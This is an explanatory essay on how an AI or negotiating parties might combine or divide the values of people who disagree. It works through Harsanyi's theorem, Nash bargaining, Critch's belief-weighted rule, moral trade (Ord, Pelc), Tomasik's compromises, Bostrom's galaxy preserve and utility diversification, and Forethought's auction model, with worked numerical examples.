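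Even a perfect measure of wellbeing would be of limited use as the common unit. Someone who wants to keep galaxies wild isn't asking the AI to make her happier, so we can't find her weight by measuring how happy wild galaxies would make her. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also question whether Harsanyi's utilities measure wellbeing, because these utilities come from rankings of gambles. Greaves thinks this is mostly a dispute about words, because "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one.

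The Nash product avoids these difficulties, and a nation gains nothing under it by claiming to care ten times as much. But it needs a disagreement point, which is what each nation would get without a deal, and nations can argue about that too. If A would get 20 galaxies without a deal and B would get none, the AI maximizes (*a* − 20)(100 − *a*), which gives A 60 galaxies and B 40. Critch warns that each side has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

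### When the nations disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, whereas Critch's main result concerns parties whose probabilities differ. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

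They could have the robot cut the cake in half, which gives each of them 20. Or the robot could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so would Bob. Both prefer the second plan, although it is a bet on the cake's color, which neither of them cares about.

No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is *r*, splitting the cake equally always scores 20, and giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*. The robot therefore gives Alice all of it only if *r* is at least 2/3, and gives Bob all of it only if *r* is at most 1/3. No fixed *r* meets both conditions, so the robot needs a weight that depends on the colour it sees.

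We can find the right rule by writing down what the two parties want before the AI observes anything. An AI on the Pareto frontier maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, where each party's expectation uses that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is an average over the things the AI might observe, so the AI can plan for each possible observation separately. If it observes *o*, it should choose the action that maximizes

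*w*ᴬ*P*ᴬ(*o*) × (A's expected utility given *o*) + *w*ᴮ*P*ᴮ(*o*) × (B's expected utility given *o*),

where *P*ᴬ(*o*) is the probability that A gave to *o* in advance. Each party's starting weight is therefore multiplied by how strongly that party predicted what happened. If the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, their ratio stays fixed, and we are back to Harsanyi's sum.

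Now suppose A and B start with equal weights and their AI is about to receive a signal from a distant telescope. A thinks there is a 90% chance that the signal will be positive, and B thinks there is a 10% chance. If the signal is positive, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. If both nations value galaxies linearly, the AI then gives all 100 galaxies to A.

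B would also have lost everything if the probabilities had been 51% and 49%, since any difference breaks a tie between linear values. When the weights start further apart, it may take several signals to reverse their order. A second signal that favored A as strongly as the first would raise the ratio to 81 to one. B could recover its influence by predicting later observations better than A, but only if the AI hasn't already committed the galaxies.

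B would have agreed to all this in advance because it was 90% sure of winning, so it expected 90 galaxies, compared with 50 from an even split. A also expected 90. Together they expected 180 galaxies when there were only 100, so at least one of them had to be badly wrong.

If utilities are linear, this may do no harm on average. An observer who thought the signal was equally likely to be positive or negative would expect each side to get 50 galaxies on average, the same as from an even split. But if utilities are square roots, the winner gets about 98.8 galaxies and the loser about 1.2. Each nation expects a utility of about 9.1 from this, compared with 7.1 from an even split, so both sign. By the neutral observer's odds, each can expect only about 5.5, so both have agreed to a deal that leaves them worse off than an even split would.

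This seems a good reason not to defer to people's beliefs in the same way as to their values. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals are sovereign in matters of taste, but that their empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference. There is a similar suggestion in the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. An AI could estimate probabilities better than any of the people it serves, and act on what they would want if they had its estimates.

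An AI that follows extrapolated volition would do something like this anyway, since it acts on what people would want if they knew more. A and B would then share the AI's estimate of the signal, and their weights would not change. Critch's result is most relevant to nations that make a deal now and build their present beliefs into it. He assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind.

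Critch discusses another odd consequence of the rule, which is that the AI behaves as if either A is right about both the facts and what is worth pursuing, or B is right about both. He calls this a fiction, and says people often regard such mixing of "is" and "ought" as a mistake. When B is wrong about a telescope, the AI gives B's values less weight only because B agreed to stake its influence on the prediction, not because the error makes those values worse.

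### What Alice and Bob keep after they merge

Replacing two parties with one maximizer is open to an objection even if they share beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob both value cake linearly and want to merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is larger, the agent gives her every cake. If Bob's is larger, he gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest incentive can lead it to give all of Alice's to Bob. None of these outcomes looks like an agreement between two people who wanted the agent to respect them both.

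The two nations could toss a coin to decide which kind of agent to build, but the loser would then have nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. Once they have merged, nothing requires the agent to respect each nation separately. It can't decide to treat them fairly in a situation they didn't foresee, because fairness between them isn't part of its objective.

A commenter on the forum post about Harsanyi's theorem gives a sharper version of the difficulty. One party gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same preference for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that is certain to make paperclips leaves the second party worse off than a fight would, and one that is certain to make staples leaves the first party worse off. Tossing a coin to choose between paperclips and staples gives each party a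 50% chance, which both prefer to fighting. But no maximizer of expected utility can strictly prefer the toss to both of its outcomes.

Another commenter replies that the parties can toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximizer for the winner, which gives each party the expected utility they agreed on. The first commenter accepts that this works but finds it unsatisfying, because the parties have done all the work of finding a fair outcome and the AI doesn't embody their joint preferences.

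The best reply in favor of merging is that Alice and Bob, as described, have no reason to mind the risk of getting nothing. Because their values are linear, an even chance of getting all the cake is as good to them as half of it, and a gamble that raises the expected amount is better. Suppose either A's or B's preferred use of the galaxies will turn out to be 10% more productive, with equal probability. An AI that gives the two nations' values equal weight would wait to find out which, then give all 100 galaxies to that side. Each nation's expected value is half of 110, or 55, compared with 52.5 under an even split.

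If this still seems unfair, we may be imagining parties whose values aren't linear, or who care about fairness for its own sake. A weighted sum can account for both. As we saw, it divides the galaxies when values level off. Now suppose that values are linear, but each nation also loses *k* units of utility for every galaxy of difference between the two shares. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving everything to A scores 51 − 100*k* and an even split scores 50, so the AI chooses the even split if *k* is more than 0.01. At these weights, nations that value fairness even slightly don't need to add it as a separate rule, but at 0.9 and 0.1, *k* would have to be more than 0.4, which is forty times as high.

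This is a good answer to the complaint that a merged agent can't be fair. It is less convincing about trust, since it assumes that the AI knows both parties' real utilities and that both will accept the outcome. Alice can claim that she would be terribly upset to get no cake, and if the AI believes her, she gets more. Critch expects the same problem with beliefs, which players may misreport to make the AI's decisions look more important to them. A very capable AI might detect the lies, but the two nations have to negotiate before they have built one.

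Critch and Russell hope that making the implicit bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They also point out that the parties usually go on living alongside the AI they built. A nation that has lost all 100 galaxies still has its government, and perhaps an army. It accepted the gamble because its chances looked good, but now it would lose nothing by trying to sabotage the AI. If it had kept a share of its own to use or trade, it would have something to protect.

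## Victoria and Paul: trading between separate shares

Two parties who keep separate shares can still cooperate by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two close friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to organizations that help people in poor countries. He is a contractualist, roughly meaning he thinks morality consists of rules people could agree to live by, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. He enjoys many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient.

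Victoria and Paul are each frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice, so they strike a deal. Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping it up.

Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, and she wouldn't give 1% of her income for that cause alone. She agrees to it because the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul wouldn't give up meat for the animals, but he does it because Victoria then gives several hundred dollars a year to the poor. They still disagree about ethics as much as before.

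Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat when the stranger only wants the money. It excludes cases such as two charity directors swapping a car for a website redesign. Both directors may think the swap makes the world better, but they trade because they need different things, and could do so just as well if their moral views were identical.

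People can also trade when they are on opposite sides of an issue. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead, which they both like. They may still agree to this even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. By Rebecca's estimate, the two campaign gifts together would then be worth only $500 to gun rights, while the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. She should accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her own campaign. If the campaigns didn't conflict, her $1,000 would have its full effect, and a dollar for Oxfam would have to do more than half as much good.

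### Settling issues together

Victoria and Paul's deal depends on combining two issues. Paul would have no reason to change his diet, or Victoria her donations, if they discussed that issue alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* how much can depend on whether issues are combined. Like Plant, they imagine a bargain between the moral theories that one person finds plausible, and use Nash's solution to settle it.

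Their example is Jenny, who has 50% confidence in a utilitarian theory and 50% in common-sense morality. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. Under the utilitarian theory, where the money goes matters most, and killing one is slightly better than letting two die. Under common-sense morality, not killing matters most, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

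| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the theories conflict directly on both. They have equal standing, so the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are equally likely, and the expected score under each theory is 0. There is a one-in-four chance that Jenny kills someone and funds the homeless, which is terrible according to both theories.

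If she bargains over both decisions at once, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, so each theory scores 9. Compared with the coin tosses, each theory gains 9.5 on the issue it treats as more important and loses 0.5 on the other. Splitting every issue equally prevents this exchange, even though it looks fair.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the difference against the bargaining approach. Nobody can bargain over every decision in her life at once, and any smaller bundle is arbitrary. A weighted sum avoids this problem, provided the units stay fixed from one decision to the next and both theories treat the issues as separate. With equal weights, common-sense morality's 19 points outweigh the utilitarian theory's 1 point on killing, while the utilitarian theory outweighs common-sense morality on the money. Jenny gets the same result if she decides one issue at a time.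 This is one reason they tentatively prefer maximizing expected moral value, which is a weighted sum with confidence levels as weights.

Parties with separate shares have to find these exchanges themselves. Ord describes two people who could each spend a Sunday afternoon working alone or achieve more by working together on one project. Each would slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, or whoever gets help can move some charitable donations to the other's preferred cause. Ord finds that moving donations usually gives both a better result than the coin, because they can choose a payment where the giver loses less than the other gains.

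But trade requires several separate issues. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Pelc describes a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software. Neither cares much about the other's cause, so each can adopt the other's practice with little sacrifice. If everyone had one such issue and was indifferent to the rest, and trading took no effort or money, everyone could get full cooperation on their own issue, as if they had all agreed from the start. Political polarization makes this harder because people's views on many issues come to follow their party. If two people disagree about everything, and each issue matters equally to both, they have nothing to exchange.

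### Compromise instead of a contest

Victoria and Paul can refuse to trade and carry on as before, but the factions in Tomasik's scenarios have no such safe fallback. His deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on everything within reach. If they are equally matched, each side's expected score is 50 out of 100.

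Tomasik suggests the welfarists could offer to eliminate only 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some copies of everything, and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that don't suffer. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as winning, each side is certain to get about 60% of the value of winning. In another scenario, a robotics company trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. The legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need, which prevents much of the suffering with little loss to the company.

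Why compromise is better than a contest depends on each side's attitude to risk. For risk-neutral factions with linear values, such as the paperclip and staple maximizers, a contest is as good as a guaranteed share equal to their chance of winning, at least if fighting wastes no resources. They then gain from a compromise only if some resources matter more to one than to the other. In Tomasik's example, one faction wants to make paperclips and needs planets with iron and carbon for steel. The other wants to simulate happy minds and needs stars for energy, so each can give up the resources it needs less.

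A risk-averse faction also benefits from certainty. Suppose a hundred egoists each want one immortal copy of themselves, and each has a 1% chance of winning a contest for the resources. If they compromise, they can all have their copies for a tiny part of the resources, so each becomes almost certain to get nearly everything she wants. Tomasik compares this to insurance and points out that only one side has to be risk-averse. An insurance company hardly minds a single loss, but it can still profit from covering a customer who does.

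A compromise also has to divide the gains. If the two camps have even odds of winning a fight, any point on Tomasik's curve that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting. Maximizing the Nash product gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists 63. At the earlier odds of 80 to 20, the welfarists are the weaker camp and get only about 33, so an AI that guaranteed both camps the equivalent of even odds would nearly double what the welfarists get.

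Tomasik thinks a faction that expects to grow shouldn't settle too early. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Holding out can backfire, though. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. With three or more factions, some may do better by leaving the general agreement and making their own. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the gains in such cases, which can give different answers.

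### Trade and a weighted sum

Under some conditions, trading between separate shares and optimizing a blended objective produce the same result. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The faction that wants happy minds values a star at 3 and a planet at 1, and the paperclip faction values a star at 1 and a planet at 3. If each starts with half of everything, each values its share at 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200. If the paperclip faction then trades its 50 stars for the other faction's 50 planets, each values its share at 300.

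This outcome is on the Pareto frontier. If neither faction cares what the other does with its share, and trading uses up no resources, we can show this with what economists call the first welfare theorem. Suppose both factions can trade as much as they like at an exchange rate of one planet per star. If another arrangement were better for one faction, the resources it gave that faction would have to be worth more than the faction's share at this rate, or the faction would have traded for them already. If the arrangement were no worse for the other faction, the resources it gave that faction would have to be worth at least as much as its share, or it could have traded for them and used what was left to get something more. The two factions would then hold resources worth more than everything there is, which is impossible.

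The same outcome also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose we plot every pair of utilities that the factions could reach, including by lottery. A lottery between two arrangements gives expected utilities on the straight line between them, so the set of pairs has no dents. We can therefore draw a line through any point on the set's outer edge so that the whole set is on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights, and no point in the set has a higher weighted sum than the point we drew the line through. In our example, equal weights work, because a star adds 3 to the sum in one faction's hands and 1 in the other's. Unequal weights also work if neither is more than three times the other.

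Optimizing a blended objective can therefore achieve whatever trade achieves, if the designers choose the right weights. The main practical difference is that under trade, nobody has to choose the weights, because they follow from the starting shares and the prices. They also adjust to the units in which utilities are measured. If we multiply all of the paperclip faction's utilities by ten, it trades exactly as before, and the weight that fits the outcome falls to a tenth. Equal weights fixed in advance would now give that faction everything. To choose weights that match the result of trade, the designers would have to know everyone's values and predict their trades.

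Separate shares also guarantee each faction a minimum, since it can refuse any trade that leaves it with less than 200. A weighted sum offers no such guarantee. With weights of 0.8 for happy minds and 0.2 for paperclips, even a planet adds more to the sum if the happy-minds faction gets it (0.8 against 0.6), so the paperclip faction gets nothing.

Even the right weights may not determine the outcome. In the example with 100 identical galaxies, every split scores the same under equal weights, so an AI would need an additional rule to choose 50 for each party. The parties don't need that rule if they already own 50 galaxies each.

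The argument that trade reaches the frontier relies on several assumptions. One is that everyone always has some use for more resources. An egoist who already has her copies, for example, may leave the rest of her galaxies empty because she wants nothing in return for them. Another is that markets work well. With few buyers and sellers, or poor information, Tomasik expects the theorem to hold only in a weaker form, since each side may hold out for a better price or lie about what it wants. The parties also need to have the same beliefs. Otherwise they may bet against each other and, as Critch found, no fixed weights will describe what they agree to.

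The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody cares what others do with their shares. It holds in Pelc's example of a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts, so that one works at Christmas and the other on the Sabbath. Each cares about keeping their own holy day and doesn't mind how the other spends it. But Victoria cares what Paul eats. If they had divided their resources and traded only goods for their own use, Paul would have kept eating meat.

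Pelc would reserve the term "moral trade" for cases like Victoria's, in which each side would prefer the other to share its beliefs. Trade can still reach the frontier in these cases if the parties can make deals about each other's conduct as well as goods. But being able to sell a change in conduct also makes threats possible. Two-party deals also may not provide moral public goods, which many people value a little but nobody would pay for alone.

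### Trust and moral objections

Deals about conduct are hard to monitor. Paul can inspect fruit before he pays for it, but Victoria isn't there when he eats lunch. Ord calls this a problem of *factual trust*. Friends may take each other's word, and strangers can ask for donation receipts once a year and end the deal if they don't get them. Each wants the deal to continue, so each has a reason to keep to it.

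They could also each leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they cheat. A large enough deposit works even when cheating is hard to detect. If breaking the deal were worth $200 to Paul and he had a 10% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than $2,000 would remove his incentive to cheat.

Some moral theories make people more trustworthy than others. Ord points out that when nobody can enforce a deal and there is no reputation to lose, most forms of consequentialism imply that it would be wrong for a consequentialist to keep her side of the deal. Someone who believes that breaking promises is always wrong would be a safer partner, even for a consequentialist.

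*Counterfactual trust* is harder to secure. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and he has to believe that she wouldn't have increased her donations anyway. If there was a 30% chance that Paul would have given up meat without the deal, Victoria is getting only 70% of the benefit she seems to be getting. Paul may not know the true figure himself, so receipts and deposits don't help. The problem is worse for longer deals, because it is harder to say what someone would have been doing in ten years than next month. Ord recommends short deals, of about a year, between people who know each other well. An AI that had correctly worked out what both people want might be able to tell them what each would have done without the deal, which two friends would have to guess.

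Some people may object to moral trade on principle. A vegetarian who thinks above all that she must not eat meat may see less value in stopping someone else. Ord replies that if she objects to animal suffering, she must see some value in other people causing less of it. She may also doubt that a gift to the poor has moral worth if the donor only wants something in return. Ord replies that society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison. He also cites Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. Paul's compassion for animals might grow in the same way after a few years without meat.

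This is a fairly good defence of the traders, but other people's moral views matter too. Ord accepts that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, because many trades will also please outsiders. That seems less certain if the holders of some views have far more to offer than others, since they could trade for changes that everyone else dislikes.

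Trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord answers that people would stop offering to pay if their offers made things worse. That would limit the damage, but it would also prevent the good trades. He admits that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas.

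### Would people agree to trade?

A few organized attempts show some demand for such trades. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states exchange votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader still got one towards the 5% he needed to qualify for federal funding. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that vote swapping was legal.

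A site called Repledge tried to arrange the kind of trade Rebecca and Christopher made over guns, but for party donations. Before the 2012 election, it offered to match Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any exchange took place. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for advice, and he suspects that legal uncertainty ended the project. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved it and that the founder lacked the roughly $2 million needed to run it.

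Pelc tested how ordinary people would respond to such offers in two survey experiments with 4,383 Americans. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause. Some had chosen between the two parties, and others between the pro-choice and pro-life sides on abortion. They then imagined that an opponent named Taylor planned to give $100 to the other side, and that a friend suggested they both give their money to a charity instead. Respondents had picked the charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group, which Pelc chose because opinions on these causes had little to do with party. In the party version, 86.2% agreed to the deal, compared with 73% in the abortion version.

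In the second experiment, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive. He surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign. The money would go to public parks, and the opponent was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the other party. About 83% still agreed (88% of moderate respondents and 78% of strong partisans). The opponent's level of commitment made almost no difference.

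Pelc's formula for the payoffs suggests that strong partisans would be more reluctant because they have more to gain by cheating and more to lose by being cheated. He had expected them to be more reluctant because they would be giving up more than a typical partner. Let *g* be the value to a partisan of each dollar that goes to her party, and also the harm of each dollar that goes to the other party. Let *c* be the value of each dollar that goes to parks. If both people donate to their parties, the gifts cancel and she gets 0. If both keep the deal, she gets 200*c*, so being more partisan doesn't make an honest deal any worse for her. If only she cheats, she gets 100*g* + 100*c*, and if only the other person cheats, she gets 100*c* − 100*g*.

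The reasons people gave in the first experiment are consistent with this. When Pelc asked for their main concern, 27% in the party version and 23% in the abortion version said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal. Only 4% and 12% said they would be betraying their beliefs, while 14% and 17% thought people shouldn't make deals based on political or moral beliefs.

Some respondents nevertheless seem to have found trading distasteful. Before making the offer, Pelc told half of the first sample that members of Congress often trade votes. He expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it reduced support. The effect was concentrated among people who judged actions mainly by rules and duties, and disappeared among those who judged mainly by consequences. Tomasik mentions related findings on *sacred values*, which people refuse to exchange for money. Offering people money can make them less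 willing to compromise, but they are more open to giving up one sacred value for another. So if a market priced everything in dollars, people might not make some trades that they would accept in kind.

Pelc also looked at whether trading made people friendlier towards the other party. In the second experiment, respondents who had just heard that their opponent accepted the deal were slightly more tolerant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, an abstract for a paper on the same experiments, Pelc is more optimistic and says that trading may itself reduce polarization. The result comes from one imaginary exchange, so it is weak evidence either way.

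The high rates of agreement are probably an upper limit on what a real market would achieve. Nobody in the surveys gave up any money or had to check whether Taylor had kept the deal. Many respondents might never have given $100 to a party, so they lost nothing they valued by redirecting it to a children's hospital. In a real market, this would be Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, because a committed donor on the other side would be giving up a real donation in exchange for their partner giving up one they would never have made.

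## Near galaxies for some values, distant galaxies for others

Victoria and Paul's deal is fragile because each has to live differently and trust the other to do so. Two parties could avoid this problem if they wanted different parts of the universe. People with satiable, human-centred values might keep the Milky Way, and people with linear values might take all the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted without changing how it lives.

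Bostrom suggested something similar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that takes hedonistic utilitarianism to be the objective moral truth, so it always maximizes the balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert everything it can reach into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would rather keep a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, and he thinks someone could choose this and still give morality great weight.

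Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes this passage and objects to it. The other galaxies turn out the same whether or not we keep the preserve, so he thinks they can't affect whether keeping it is right. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. Justifying the preserve by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference.

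On linear values, losing a tiny fraction of the universe can be an enormous loss. But Häggström's objection applies to someone who could have every galaxy by choosing to. A utilitarian who has to bargain may expect only half the galaxies if talks fail, or an even chance of getting none. If giving up the Milky Way gets her all the other galaxies, she produces far more pleasure by accepting.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a bargain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. In their example, most people have common-sense moral views, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the smaller group fills the other galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could lead to this outcome even if one group were much smaller than the other.

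The most detailed version is *Stratified Utopia*, which Cleo Nardo published on the forum LessWrong in October 2025. Nardo distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Mundane values need only human-scale amounts of resources, concern the near future, and give weight to physical things as well as the patterns in them. Exotic values are linear, give all times equal weight, and can be satisfied by computer simulations. Nardo imagines a universe arranged in layers around Earth, which stays much as it is now but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries or inhabit virtual worlds, and the outermost layers may contain nothing we would recognize as a mind.

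### The bargain in numbers

Nardo gives a small example with two parties, whom we can call M (mundane) and E (exotic). If *x* is the share of near resources that goes to E, and *y* is the share of distant resources that goes to E, their utilities are

*U*ₘ = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

*U*ₑ = *x* + 100*y*.

M therefore values all the near resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while E values them the other way round.

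| Arrangement | *x* | *y* | M's utility | E's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to M, distant to E | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Near to E, distant to M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to M | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

Suppose equal division is the disagreement point. The two utilities add up to 101 + 99(*y* − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 200 when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Equal division gives the parties a total of 101, so their gains can't add up to more than 99. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the best possible Nash product is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. The parties achieve it only if M gets everything near and E gets everything distant.

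The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. M would gain the most, 49.995, by getting all the near resources and 49.5% of the distant ones, which would leave E at its disagreement value of 50.5. E's maximum gain is the same because the example is symmetrical, so the two parties must gain equally. The only point on the Pareto frontier where they do gives each party a value of 100, and each gets about 99% of its maximum gain.

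The Nash solution stays the same even if the parties start with very different shares. If E starts with 90% of all resources and M with 10%, maximizing the Nash product still gives M all the near resources and E all the distant ones. This holds as long as each party starts with at least about 2%, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about small groups. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is more sensitive to the starting shares, and from a 90–10 start it gives E about 7% of the near resources as well.

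An AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' values also gives the near resources to M and the distant ones to E, unless one party's weight is more than 100 times the other's.

Both utilities in the example are linear, though, so the trade doesn't depend on M being satiable. Like the earlier trade between stars and planets, it works because each party has some of what the other values more.

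### A satiable goal inside a single objective

Satiable values can be satisfied with few resources even if all galaxies are alike. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considers people who can't agree on one goal for an AI, or who fear they have specified it wrongly. They could give the AI a mixture of the leading candidates, which he calls *utility diversification*. He thinks that if an AI has vast resources, giving human values some weight may matter more than giving no weight to anything else.

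One of his formulas combines a goal *U*₁, which may have no upper limit, with a goal *U*₂ that always lies between 0 and 1. When *U*₁ is zero or positive, the AI maximizes

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂) + *εU*₂.

Here *γ* is the weight on the limited goal, and *ε* is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in that goal even when *U*₁ is zero. (When *U*₁ is negative, a slightly different formula ensures that satisfying *U*₂ still helps.)

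Suppose the designers make a mistake and *U*₁ is the number of galaxies the AI fills with paperclips. They also included a *U*₂ that rises from 0 to 1 if humanity can live well in the Milky Way, with *γ* = 0.1. An AI with 100 billion galaxies scores 100 billion if it uses them all for paperclips. If it leaves the Milky Way to humanity, it scores almost 110 billion. It would give up about 9 billion galaxies if it had to in order to satisfy *U*₂ completely, but it only has to give up one.

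The result depends on multiplying the goals. If the AI added a bonus for humanity that was worth half a galaxy of paperclips, it wouldn't give up a whole galaxy to get it. Under Bostrom's formula, the bonus grows with the AI's other achievements, so satisfying humanity adds 10% however large the universe is. The formula builds in the attitude that Häggström criticized, because it measures the resources given up for the preserve as a fraction of the whole.

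Bostrom's own example involves AIs too far apart to communicate, which might still cooperate by predicting one another's choices. He defines *U*₂ as the fraction of distant AIs that build a certain object that takes few resources to build, and calculates that an AI with 100 billion galaxies would give up a billion of them to raise this fraction by one percentage point. That seems to be a slip, since his formula gives about 100 million. He then assumes that the distant AIs capture only 1% of this, that only 1% of them have any concern for humans, and that human-friendly values have only 1% of the influence within that group. Humanity would still get 1,000 galaxies on his figure, or 100 on the corrected one, which is plenty for satiable values.

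Bostrom doesn't recommend mixing in every proposed goal. A goal that is at worst neutral dilutes the value of the future a little, but a cruel one could do real harm. The case for mixing is also weaker for linear values, because two linear goals compete for every galaxy unless a single structure can serve both.

People in the preserve would also depend on how the designers had defined *U*₂. If *U*₂ reached 1 when everyone had food and shelter, the AI would have no reason to provide anything more. If resources were divided instead, these people would own the Milky Way and could decide how to use it.

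### Who gets the distant galaxies?

Giving the distant galaxies to "linear values" doesn't settle who gets them, because people with linear values may want incompatible things. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines this with a simple model of an auction for space, held after a period of very rapid AI progress. The bidders are the people who still hold power, and there are three kinds.

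*Easygoers* have satiable values, such as wanting a pleasant human society in the Milky Way. *Bodhisattvas*, named after Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings, have linear values and want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing societies. *Rivals* also have linear values but want something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves. The model assumes that the bodhisattvas are right about what is valuable.

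The easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but only bodhisattvas and rivals compete for galaxies further out. If each bodhisattva and rival has the same amount to spend and distant galaxies all cost the same, each can buy the same number. So if there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the bodhisattvas get a fraction *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the distant galaxies, and this is also roughly the fraction of possible value that the future achieves.

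The number of easygoers doesn't appear in the formula. Among a million bidders with equal wealth, 100 bodhisattvas have only a ten-thousandth of the money, but they get half of the distant galaxies if there are 100 rivals and a quarter if there are 300.

A small group of bidders may include no bodhisattvas. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *N* bidders, the expected fraction of value is ½[1 − (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ]. That is about 1% for 100 bidders, 9% for 1,000, 43% for 10,000 and nearly 50% for 100,000. Beyond that, adding bidders makes the result more predictable but hardly changes the average. These rates are very uncertain, and Forethought's estimates of the share of people who are bodhisattvas range from one in four to one in a million.

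The model is much less encouraging if linear values are common. If 10% of bidders are rivals and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas get about 0.1% of the distant galaxies. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. On that guess, if one person in 10,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up only about 0.1% of people with linear preferences, and they might disagree with each other.

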